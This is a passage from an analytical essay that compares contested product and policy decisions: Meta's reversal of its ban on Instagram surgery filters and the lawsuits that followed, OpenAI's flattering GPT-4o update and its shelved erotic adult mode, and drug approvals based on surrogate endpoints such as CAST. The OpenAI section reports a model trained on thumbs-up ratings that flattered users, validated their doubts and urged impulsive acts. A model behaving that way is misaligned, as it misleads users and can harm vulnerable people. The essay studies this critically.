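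Andrew Bosworth, who ran the company's virtual and augmented reality work, disagreed, arguing that a ban would only send users to other apps likely to be less restrained. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Complaint and Jury Demand*, he also told colleagues that he had mentioned the plan to Zuckerberg, who questioned whether the filters did "real harm".

Staff arranged to discuss the ban with Zuckerberg on April 2, 2020, and circulated the briefing document beforehand. It warned of severe effects on people who used the filters and on people who saw the results. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, wrote on March 30 that she hoped to keep the ban. The meeting never took place. Massachusetts alleges that on April 1, the day it was canceled, Zuckerberg emailed staff telling them to relax or lift the ban, because there was "clear demand" for the filters and he had seen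 "no data" that they were harmful. Tennessee quotes another reason, that the ban "felt paternalistic".

Stewart replied that she would support the decision, but said for the record, "I don't think it's the right call given the risks."

### Meta's case for allowing the filters

Zuckerberg has since defended the decision under oath. In a 2025 deposition, he said he cared about not cracking down on how people express themselves, according to the Associated Press. He added that the anecdotal examples he had seen did not convince him there was "clear evidence" of harm. In February 2026, he told a Los Angeles jury that there was a "high bar" for demonstrating harm. Platformer's *The infinite scroll goes on trial*, quoting the Financial Times, reports that he called the restrictions "paternalistic" and "overbearing" and said he had wanted to err on the side of letting people express themselves.

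Meta also compromised. Hinchliffe (2026) explains in *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?* that the company decided not to make such filters itself or recommend them to users, but still let other people create them and let users seek them out and use them.

Zuckerberg's complaint about paternalism was also a qualitative objection, and largely one of principle, so the dispute was not simply between a metric and an ethical objection. His complaint has some merit. Adults are free to wear makeup, retouch their photos and have cosmetic surgery, and many would resent an app that stopped them from using a filter to simulate surgery.

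The argument against paternalism is weaker for a 14-year-old, since most people accept that adults should make some decisions for children. Newton wrote that worrying about being paternalistic undermined the seriousness of the subject, because teenage girls were the filters' main users. The argument also doesn't cover girls who never use a filter but compare themselves with classmates who do. An age limit would have respected adults' choices and kept the filters from minors who gave their real age. An employee suggested one about a year later, but Tennessee alleges that Meta never adopted it.

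Bosworth's point about rival apps was a prediction, like the experts' warning, and deserved the same scrutiny. If nearly every teenager who lost the filters on Instagram had used them on Snapchat instead, the ban would have protected few people. But a teenager who has to open another app to find a filter may not bother, and she would see fewer altered faces on Instagram.

### "No data" as a reason to go ahead

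"No data" is evidence of safety only if researchers looked for harm and didn't find it. It can also mean that nobody looked. Massachusetts alleges that Zuckerberg's statement was false because the company had consulted experts and circulated a summary of their advice. But that doesn't prove he read the summary, and he may have meant that nobody had measured the effect of these particular filters. That would have been a fair point, since the Duke review covered photo editing in general, and the experts were giving their professional judgment.

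Even on that reading, the lack of data was a reason to collect some. An experiment that gave surgery filters to randomly chosen teenagers would have been hard to justify. But the ban had been in place for about five months, so the company could have lifted it for adults in a few countries and compared how people there and elsewhere felt about their appearance. It was already running a related survey. In March and April 2020, while staff waited for a decision, the company was asking 100,000 people how they compared themselves with others on Instagram, according to Tennessee. About one in four thought that Instagram made such comparisons worse.

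Employees did have data in the case of Project Daisy, in which Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on posts. Massachusetts quotes employees who called this one of the clearest steps, supported by research, that Instagram could take to improve well-being. The company made it an optional setting in 2021. According to an internal document from that August, fewer than 1 percent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default.

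Meta said publicly that Daisy had not worked as well as the company had hoped. Massachusetts alleges that this was untrue and that Meta was protecting revenue and time spent on the app. If the state is right, better data on the filters might not have kept the ban in place either. A manager who asks an objector for data should therefore say beforehand what result would change the decision.

### The incentive not to measure

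A rule that lets a company go ahead without data gives it a reason not to collect any. Suppose a filter earns $10 million a year, and managers think there is a 30 percent chance that a thorough study would find it harmful. They would withdraw the filter and lose the income if the study found harm, and otherwise carry on as before. The table shows the company's expected income, before paying for the study, under two rules about the burden of proof.

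| Rule | No study | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Launch unless data show harm | $10 million | $7 million |
| Launch only if data show no harm | $0 | $7 million |

The study lowers expected income by $3 million under the first rule and raises it by $7 million under the second. The filter, the study and the managers' beliefs are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the rule about what to do without data. The users who might be harmed would benefit from the study either way, but they don't decide whether to run it.

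Managers who found harm and kept the filter anyway would avoid losing income, but would then have a document that a court could use against them. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains that New Mexico's public nuisance statute covers harm that a defendant causes "knowingly", and internal research is an obvious way to prove what a company knew.

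In August 2021, as The Wall Street Journal prepared to report that Instagram was bad for teenage girls, an Instagram spokesperson warned Adam Mosseri, who runs the app, that the arguments would be hard to rebut because they came from the company's own research. The same day, Tennessee alleges, Meta began "locking down access" to sensitive work on well-being. By October, a new policy required researchers to have the communications team review their findings before sharing them, even inside the company. One researcher called this "a huge moral hazard", since it could make inconvenient findings easier to dismiss.

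Hughes and Swift (2026), in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*, report that in September 2021 Zuckerberg asked his senior managers whether the company should stop studying harm to users' mental health. According to 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*, he gave Apple as an example of a company that did not seem to do such studies. The comparison has some basis, because a company that studies its own products and then has the results published in the press can look worse than a competitor that never studied its own.

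At least some of the research continued after the question was asked, since the New Mexico court cites an August 2022 presentation on late-night use by teenagers and a June 2023 research presentation on young people's well-being. Companies also have reasons to want to know about harm. An Instagram executive told a Tennessee jury in 2026 that efforts to protect children also protect the company's profits, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. That is most plausible when harm drives people away, because a teenager who feels bad about her face but keeps opening the app doesn't cost the company money in the short run.

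A company can also measure harm privately while publishing a more flattering number. In the third quarter of 2021, Meta reported that less than 0.05 percent of views on Instagram were of content that broke its rules on suicide and self-injury. In an internal survey that year, 6.7 percent of users said they had seen self-harm content in the previous seven days. Among those aged 13 to 15, the figure was 8.4 percent.

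Both figures could be accurate. Someone who looks at 1,000 posts a week would see a violating post about once every two weeks if the rate were 0.05 percent, and the survey also counted posts that upset people without breaking any rule. But parents want to know how likely their child is to see such material, which a percentage of views doesn't measure. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, urged executives in October 2021 to focus on what users experienced. He later testified to Tennessee's investigators that he believed Zuckerberg and other leaders preferred the published metric because it gave a distorted picture of safety. The New Mexico court found only that Meta's reports were insufficient to inform the public of the risks to young users.

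### Verdicts and a settlement in 2026

In March 2026, the New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, a total of $375 million. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who used the platform because they were not properly informed of its risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The verdict therefore mainly concerned what Meta had told people rather than whether each of those users had suffered harm.

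A Los Angeles jury awarded a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., $6 million from Meta and YouTube. She had joined Instagram at 9 and said its beauty filters contributed to her body dysmorphia. She also blamed features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, so the award is weak evidence about the filters alone. The award came from a trial court, and an appeal could change it.

In August, after a second phase of the New Mexico case held without a jury, the judge found that Meta had designed features to maximize engagement, that these features were harmful to teenagers, and that its platforms were a substantial cause of a youth mental health crisis in the state. He ordered the company to pay $567 million, most of it for treatment services, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

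Meta's experts testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. The judge called their analysis too restrictive and said it was more appropriate to consider the evidence as a whole, including evidence from school staff, doctors, population surveys and Meta's own documents. This standard is much lower than the one Zuckerberg described in Los Angeles. A company that goes ahead because harm hasn't been conclusively proved may later face a court that applies the lower standard.

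The finding leaves the scientific question open. The judge relied partly on an estimate by Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. Ward drew on a 2023 survey and the medical literature, and he adjusted for other causes that the survey covered. But unhappy teenagers may also use social media more, and a survey taken at one time can't easily rule that out. The estimate also covers all social media, not just Meta's platforms. The judge accepted that other companies shared the blame and that Meta's platforms helped many people, including members of marginalized groups who found support there.

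Tennessee's case against Meta went to trial in July 2026. Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury* reports the state's claim that employees saw the harms in the company's research but that the public "warning never came". Instagram's top data scientist testified that the company wanted teenagers to open the app more often, not to spend more time in it, though he admitted that their time was rising, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. The case ended without a jury verdict; Hall (2026), in *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media*, reports that the state obtained a settlement in August.

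On August 26, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, California, Meta agreed to settle the claims of 47 states. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) reports that the deal also covers the District of Columbia and several US territories. The maximum payment of $17.1 billion is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue. Because Meta settled, the states' allegations in that case remain unproven.

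The product changes may matter more than the money. Meta agreed to a hard cap on children's daily time, pauses during use and no push notifications during school hours, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). It also promised stronger age checks and parental controls. The listed changes include limits on like counts, which Instagram employees had wanted to hide by default, but nothing about surgery filters.

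## Two ChatGPT decisions: the flattering GPT-4o update and the erotic "adult mode"

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publicly described one of its own mistakes within about a week, whereas Meta's decisions came out through leaks and lawsuits. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. Some of its testers had said before the launch that something was off.

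That October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The objections were much more specific this time, and OpenAI shelved the plan in March 2026. The evidence about that decision is weaker because most of it comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times.

### How OpenAI trained and checked the update

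OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give responses.

OpenAI later concluded that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as an AI system's single-minded pursuit of human approval. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

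Before a release, OpenAI ran four kinds of checks. Offline evaluations scored the model on fixed sets of problems in areas such as math, coding and chat. Experienced staff talked with it at length, which the company called a "vibe check". Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, their preferences between pairs of responses and how much they used ChatGPT.

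The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that OpenAI had tested several candidates and that the standout was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

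None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy. The only warning came from the vibe check, and OpenAI decided that users' positive response outweighed it. The company has since said this was "the wrong call" and promised to let such concerns block a launch.

### Why an A/B test would favor flattery

Suppose 100 people ask ChatGPT about their business ideas, and only 20 of the ideas are good. An honest version praises those 20 and criticizes the other 80, while a flattering version praises all 100. If 90 percent of people click thumbs-up on praise and 60 percent on criticism, the honest version gets 66 thumbs-up (18 for praise and 48 for criticism). The flattering version gets 90, although it has misled 80 people.

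The test would detect the damage only if some of those 80 started their businesses, lost money and blamed ChatGPT before the test ended. In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The daily return rate has a similar weakness, since people may return to a chatbot for its help or for its flattery.

The test was also not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks and then used thumbs-up clicks as one measure of whether users liked it, so a good score mostly confirmed that the training had worked. A sycophantic model would have passed at least as easily as an honest one, so by the reasoning in the earlier example of expert flags, the result was no evidence against the testers' worry.

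User feedback still deserves weight. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A company that ignored what its users liked would have to rely on its employees' taste alone. OpenAI had also released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since the model's launch, too few to show how often a tester's unease meant trouble.

### What the testers said

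OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. These warnings were vague as well as unquantified, so they gave executives nothing specific to check, unlike the bank employee's warning that customers would overdraw their accounts.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

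The two accounts are compatible if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but passed on only a complaint about tone. In that case, OpenAI mainly needed a better way to get its testers' reasons to the decision-makers. If the executives did hear the word "sycophancy", they overruled a specific objection to behavior that the company's own written principles discourage. The public record doesn't show which happened.

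In either case, OpenAI could easily have checked by giving the old and new versions the same 200 bad business plans and counting how many each one praised. Anthropic, a rival company, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was working on such tests but had not made them part of its release process.

### The rollback

OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Users began complaining right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

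Oddly, people in the A/B test liked HH, while ChatGPT's most vocal users hated it. The people who complained may have been unusual, or flattery may grate more after a few days than in a single comparison. OpenAI has not published a metric on which HH did worse than the version before it. The company seems to have judged the launch a mistake largely because of what people said about the model and its own view of how ChatGPT should behave, the kind of evidence it had set aside before the launch.

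The version OpenAI restored, called GG, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in math, science and coding. So the company again accepted some sycophancy in exchange for better scores, this time knowing about the problem.

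It is uncertain how much harm followed. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was the default for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases. GG and later versions were in use for much longer. Some of the people might have had a crisis anyway.

OpenAI also had evidence about heavy ChatGPT use before the April launch. In late 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have been the cause, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more. Even so, the result was a reason for caution about a version that brought people back more often.

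### The plan for an adult mode

OpenAI's staff argued about erotic chatbots years before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, an app called Replika was using an OpenAI model to provide artificial companions, and many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Some OpenAI employees thought it was risky to keep supplying the app, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. Replika and OpenAI stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content.

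Altman was still citing this sort of restraint in August 2025. When an interviewer asked him for a decision that had put the company's mission ahead of growth, he paused and said, "Well, we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet," according to 404 Media. The interviewer suggested that such an avatar would increase the time people spent on ChatGPT, and Altman agreed that it apparently would.

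Two months later, on October 14, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. According to Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025), the remark was unplanned and surprised OpenAI's press team. He also suggested that erotic content would help growth and revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes the Journal's reporting.

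OpenAI was worried about growth that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees in a memo that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. He set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. As far as the public knows, nobody had tested erotica on users, so the favorable number in this case was a forecast and a target.

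### Altman's case for treating adults as adults

Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive to protect people with mental health problems, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without them. He said the company had since reduced the serious risks and could relax most of the restrictions. When critics objected, he replied that "we are not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to letting adults, but not children, watch R-rated films. Fortune (2025) reports that he also promised to keep banning content that harms others and to treat users in a mental health crisis differently.

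This is mostly an argument from principle, much like Zuckerberg's complaint about paternalism, and it has force. Adults can buy erotic novels without giving the bookseller a reason. When hundreds of millions of people use one company's product to write and talk, its rules about sex affect far more people than a bookseller's. A ban also restricts every user, though it may protect only a few.

The comparison with films is limited, though, because a film doesn't remember the viewer's name or reply when the viewer is lonely. People who worried about emotional dependence could agree that erotica is harmless and still object to a chatbot that offers it within what feels like a relationship. Respect for adults' choices also doesn't apply to children who get past the age check, and OpenAI accepted that it had to keep children out.

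### The council's warning and the age checks

On the day of Altman's post, OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of outside researchers in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and child development. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the council's role is to advise, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, and adds that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make".

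OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode in January 2026. All eight members reportedly opposed the plan, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would gain access to adult mode. One member, referring to people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council it intended to go ahead despite their concerns.

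Employees had raised similar worries, including compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme content and the loss of real relationships. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president for product policy, told colleagues she opposed the plan. OpenAI fired her in January, saying she had discriminated against a male employee. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and the company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, Futurism reports.

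The objection about minors was supported by a measured error rate. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, and at one point its system classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. Many would never have looked for erotica, but those who did would have been the most likely to keep trying to access it.

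An error rate like this depends partly on how confident the company must be before it treats someone as an adult. OpenAI told Fortune that it would treat people as under 18 whenever it wasn't confident of their age, and let adults prove theirs. A stricter threshold catches more minors but also inconveniences more adults. This table assumes 100 million minors and 700 million adults, and its adult figures and stricter setting are invented.

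| Setting | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 12% (12 million) | 5% (35 million) |
| Stricter | 3% (3 million) | 20% (140 million) |

An adult who gets the teenagers' version can correct the mistake by showing identification, but a 15-year-old who gets the adult version has no reason to report the mistake. This difference favors the stricter setting, even though it makes more mistakes in total.

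### Why OpenAI shelved the plan

OpenAI had already delayed the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March, it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to work on other products first but still planned to release adult mode. On March 26, it confirmed that the feature was on hold indefinitely.

OpenAI's official reason was that there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" about the effects of erotic chats and emotional attachment, and that it wanted to do long-term research before deciding, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026). This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to launch, whereas Zuckerberg had treated missing data as a reason to allow surgery filters on Instagram.

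That can't be the whole explanation, because the evidence was no better in January, when the company planned to go ahead. The council's advice was not enough by itself either, since OpenAI kept the plan for two months after hearing it. The company defended the age checks' error rate, which the Financial Times put at over 10 percent, as in line with industry standards.

Other pressures were commercial. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). That same week, in a document for investors, OpenAI listed among the main risks to its business the lawsuits, at least eight of them, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Business Today (2026) adds that OpenAI was preparing for a possible public share offering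 and cutting what it called "side quests".

The product was also hard to build. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid explicit material. When engineers added sexual content to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out.

The timing fits the business explanation best. OpenAI announced the end of Sora, its video app, in the same week, although Sora raised quite different ethical concerns. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) describes OpenAI as giving up risky consumer features to concentrate on business customers and revenue as competition from Anthropic grew. OpenAI might have dropped a text-only erotic mode with modest expected income that week even if the council had approved of it.

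But the ethical objections may have contributed to the commercial ones. Investors worried about OpenAI's reputation because other people thought the product could hurt someone. After the council's warning became public in March, news coverage of any harm from adult mode would have said that the company's own experts had predicted it. The ethical objections and the technical trouble may also have caused some of the earlier delays. Without those delays, the feature would have been on sale before the investors' doubts mattered.

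The reporting doesn't show how much each of these causes mattered. Its sources are mostly anonymous, and an employee who opposed the feature and an investor who disliked it would each tend to remember their own objection as the important one. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, notes that OpenAI had "nothing further to add".

Adult mode had not returned by September 2026, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that it had no launch date and that ChatGPT's existing limits on erotica still applied. In August, OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT with tighter restrictions on explicit sexual content for users it identifies as 13 to 17 (Elgan, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, 2026).

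### Comparing the two decisions

| | GPT-4o update | Adult mode |
|---|---|---|
| Objectors | Some expert testers | The whole council, some staff and investors |
| Objection | The model "felt" slightly off | Emotional dependence, access by minors |
| Number behind it | None | 12% of minors classed as adults |
| Case for launching | Good evaluations and A/B test | Adults' freedom, expected growth |
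| Outcome | Launched, then withdrawn | Delayed, then shelved |

The adult mode case only weakly supports the idea that objections succeed when they are specific and quantified. In January the objection was specific, unanimous and partly quantified, and OpenAI still planned to go ahead. By the time it backed down, investors were objecting too. The testers of HH had no such allies and much less time, since HH was released soon after its test, while adult mode was shelved five months after it was announced.

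The evidence for launching HH was also stronger than the evidence for launching adult mode. Executives who launched HH could point to real users who had tried the model and liked it. Those who wanted adult mode had a principle and a revenue forecast, which some of their own investors doubted, so holding it back meant giving up less measured benefit.

If OpenAI had delayed the GPT-4o update and the testers had been wrong, users would only have gone a few weeks without some modest improvements. Launching a flattering model exposed ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users to bad advice. If just one in a million of them had made a serious mistake because of it, that would be 500 people. Even a vague concern justified a short delay to find out what the testers meant.

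A needless delay to adult mode would have done more harm than a needless delay to HH, since adults would have lost a freedom for months or years and some would have taken their money to a competitor. But a mistaken launch would have been harder to undo. OpenAI could replace HH in a day, and the users who complained loudest wanted it gone. People who had formed a sexual or romantic attachment to ChatGPT would not have wanted adult mode withdrawn. When OpenAI moved everyone from GPT-4o to the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users were distraught, and one quoted by 404 Media wrote, "I literally talk to nobody". If the council was right about dependence, withdrawing adult mode would have hurt the people who depended on it.

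## Drug approvals based on surrogate endpoints

Nobody knows whether OpenAI's advisers were right about adult mode, because the feature never launched. Drug approvals are more informative. When the FDA approves a drug because it shrinks tumors or improves a laboratory value, a later trial often measures whether patients live longer or feel better, which can show whether people were right to trust the favorable number or to doubt it. The best of these trials assign treatments at random, as an A/B test does.

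### What makes a surrogate valid

A surrogate endpoint is valid only if a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on patients. A surrogate can track patients' health closely without meeting this condition. For example, people with yellow fingers get more lung cancer because many of them smoke, but a soap that removed the stain would not prevent cancer.

Suppose a drug suppresses irregular heartbeats in people who have had a heart attack. Several causal links could affect whether they survive:

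- Drug → fewer irregular beats → fewer deaths
- Damaged heart → irregular beats and deaths
- Drug → other effects on the heart → more deaths

The drug's total effect on deaths is *bs* + *d*, where *s* is its effect on the irregular beats, *b* is the change in deaths for each unit of *s*, and *d* is the effect on deaths of everything else the drug does. If the beats are only a sign of a damaged heart and don't cause deaths themselves, *b* is zero and suppressing them prevents no deaths. If the drug also harms the heart in some other way, *d* can outweigh any benefit from suppressing the beats. A trial that counts only heartbeats measures *s* but provides no information about *b* or *d*.

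To find out whether a surrogate works, researchers gather many trials that measured both the surrogate and patient outcomes, and check whether the drugs that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcomes more. Blood pressure does well on this test, but common surrogates for cancer drugs do worse. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes only a weak to moderate association between patients' survival and measures such as tumor response or the time before a cancer grows.

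The FDA sometimes accepts a surrogate before it has passed this test. Under its accelerated approval program, which began in 1992, a company can sell a drug for a serious condition with an unmet need if the drug's effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Outside cancer, the FDA often has little earlier experience with a surrogate. *Expediting treatments in the 21st century* calculates that each surrogate in the program has been used for an average of 5.4 diseases in cancer but only 1.1 elsewhere.

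### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Extra heartbeats are common after a heart attack, and people who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors concluded that suppressing the beats would save lives. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed them well. The FDA had approved the drugs for life-threatening arrhythmias, and for milder ones that caused symptoms if the doctor thought the benefit justified the risk. But Maloney (1989) explains in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that doctors also used them to suppress benign extra beats. By 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs, according to the manufacturers' estimates.

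The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats prevented deaths. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, but few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried the drugs, and about three-quarters responded well enough to continue. The researchers randomly assigned these patients to keep taking a drug that had worked for them or to take a matching placebo. The surrogate endpoint had therefore already improved in every patient who entered the main comparison.

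The original plan used a one-tailed statistical test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, in this case fewer deaths. Researchers who don't expect a drug to increase deaths would naturally choose such a test. In April 1989, an independent safety board reviewed the early results and was surprised to find that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped giving both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after an average of ten months.

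| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Of the 755 patients on active drugs in CAST, 432 took encainide and 323 took flecainide. Compared with placebo, the drugs led to about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, or one for every 21 treated. If suppressing irregular heartbeats saved 10 lives per 1,000, the drugs' other effects must have caused 58 deaths per 1,000. CAST measured only the net effect, and its researchers did not know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths. It would be wrong to apply the same rate to all 200,000 people taking the drugs, since many had other conditions.

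The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), researchers stopped that part early too, after an excess of cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

### Doubts before the results

Some experts had questioned the surrogate well before CAST. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's history of the debate. Bernard Lown, a respected cardiologist, believed that extra beats could cause sudden death, but warned that only a minority of patients needed drugs to suppress them. The FDA and the drug companies then held a conference on whether trials had to measure deaths or could measure extra beats instead.

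In Holman's account, the companies supported the cardiologist who led the expert panel, most speakers favored the cheaper surrogate, and critics asked several times for a discussion but did not get one. The FDA accepted the surrogate even though several of its staff acknowledged that suppressing irregular heartbeats did not guarantee that a drug would help patients. Leefmann assumes this account is correct and does not check it. If it is, the doubters had a specific scientific objection and lost to people with a financial interest in the answer.

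David Rind, then a trainee doctor, had a different doubt. Specialists at his hospital tried one drug after another on patients with dangerous arrhythmias until they found one that worked in the laboratory. Patients for whom they found a drug lived longer than the others. In Sensible Medicine's *Most Important*, Rind recalls asking how the specialists knew that these patients wouldn't have lived longer anyway, perhaps because hearts that responded to a drug were healthier.

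Rind wrote this long after CAST had proved the skeptics right, and people tend to remember the questions they were right to ask. He also describes a 35-year-old man who died the night after doctors ordered encainide for him. His death is weak evidence about the drug, because he was ill enough to be waiting for a heart transplant and CAST didn't study patients like him.

A small trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, had already produced a more worrying result. The cardiologist John Hampton and his group in Nottingham, England, began the trial in 1980, according to another column on Sensible Medicine. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that within six weeks, nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with one of 47 on placebo. If the drug made no difference to survival, a gap that large would occur only about 1 percent of the time. Yet the researchers concluded that lorcainide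 was "an effective anti-arrhythmic agent" and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

Lorcainide did well on the surrogate endpoint, severe arrhythmias. In the sixth week, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients with usable recordings had them, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But patients who had died had no recordings, so if lorcainide had killed those with the worst arrhythmias, their deaths would have made the drug look better.

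### The ethical objection to a placebo group

According to some accounts of CAST, doctors thought it unethical to give some patients a placebo. This is plausible because the drugs were already on the market, and a doctor who believed they prevented sudden death would have been reluctant to let chance decide who received them. If doctors did object, their ethical objection favored the same drugs as the misleading metric.

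A later dispute concerned ablation, in which doctors destroy small areas of heart tissue to treat atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm. A letter published by HMP Global Learning Network argued that a trial comparing ablation with a sham procedure "should never have been performed". One of its reasons was that doctors can watch the fibrillation stop during the operation, which is another surrogate endpoint. Before that trial, Lown Institute's *The CABANA trial* had argued that the benefits doctors saw might come from bias or the placebo effect. It quoted Rita Redberg's reply to people who call such trials unethical: "I think it's unethical not to!" In the sham-controlled trial, ablation did better than the sham procedure.

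Most objections to placebos depend on a factual belief that the treatment works, although they sound like objections of principle because they appeal to a doctor's duty to the patient. In CAST that belief was false, and patients on placebo fared better than those on the drugs. In the ablation trial it was largely true, but the trial gave doctors better reasons to hold it. A review board that hears this objection should ask whether the belief is based on patients' outcomes or only on a surrogate.

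Doctors still disagree about which patients the CAST result applies to. A 2026 review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, accepts the warning against flecainide for people who have had a heart attack and whose hearts pump weakly, but argues that doctors have wrongly extended it to patients CAST never studied, including people with other diseases of the heart muscle. The review is right that a lack of data on these patients doesn't show harm, but it leaves safety unproven too, and a doctor who remembers CAST has good reason to want a trial first. The dispute is partly about the burden of proof, which CAST can't settle.

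### Aducanumab and Alzheimer's disease

Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, removes plaques of the protein amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Craven (2021), in *FDA approves aducanumab for use in Alzheimer's disease*, reports that two large trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, stopped in March 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. That October, the manufacturer, Biogen, announced that it would seek approval based on data that had arrived after the analysis that ended the trials. The drug now appeared to slow patients' decline in EMERGE, but not in ENGAGE.

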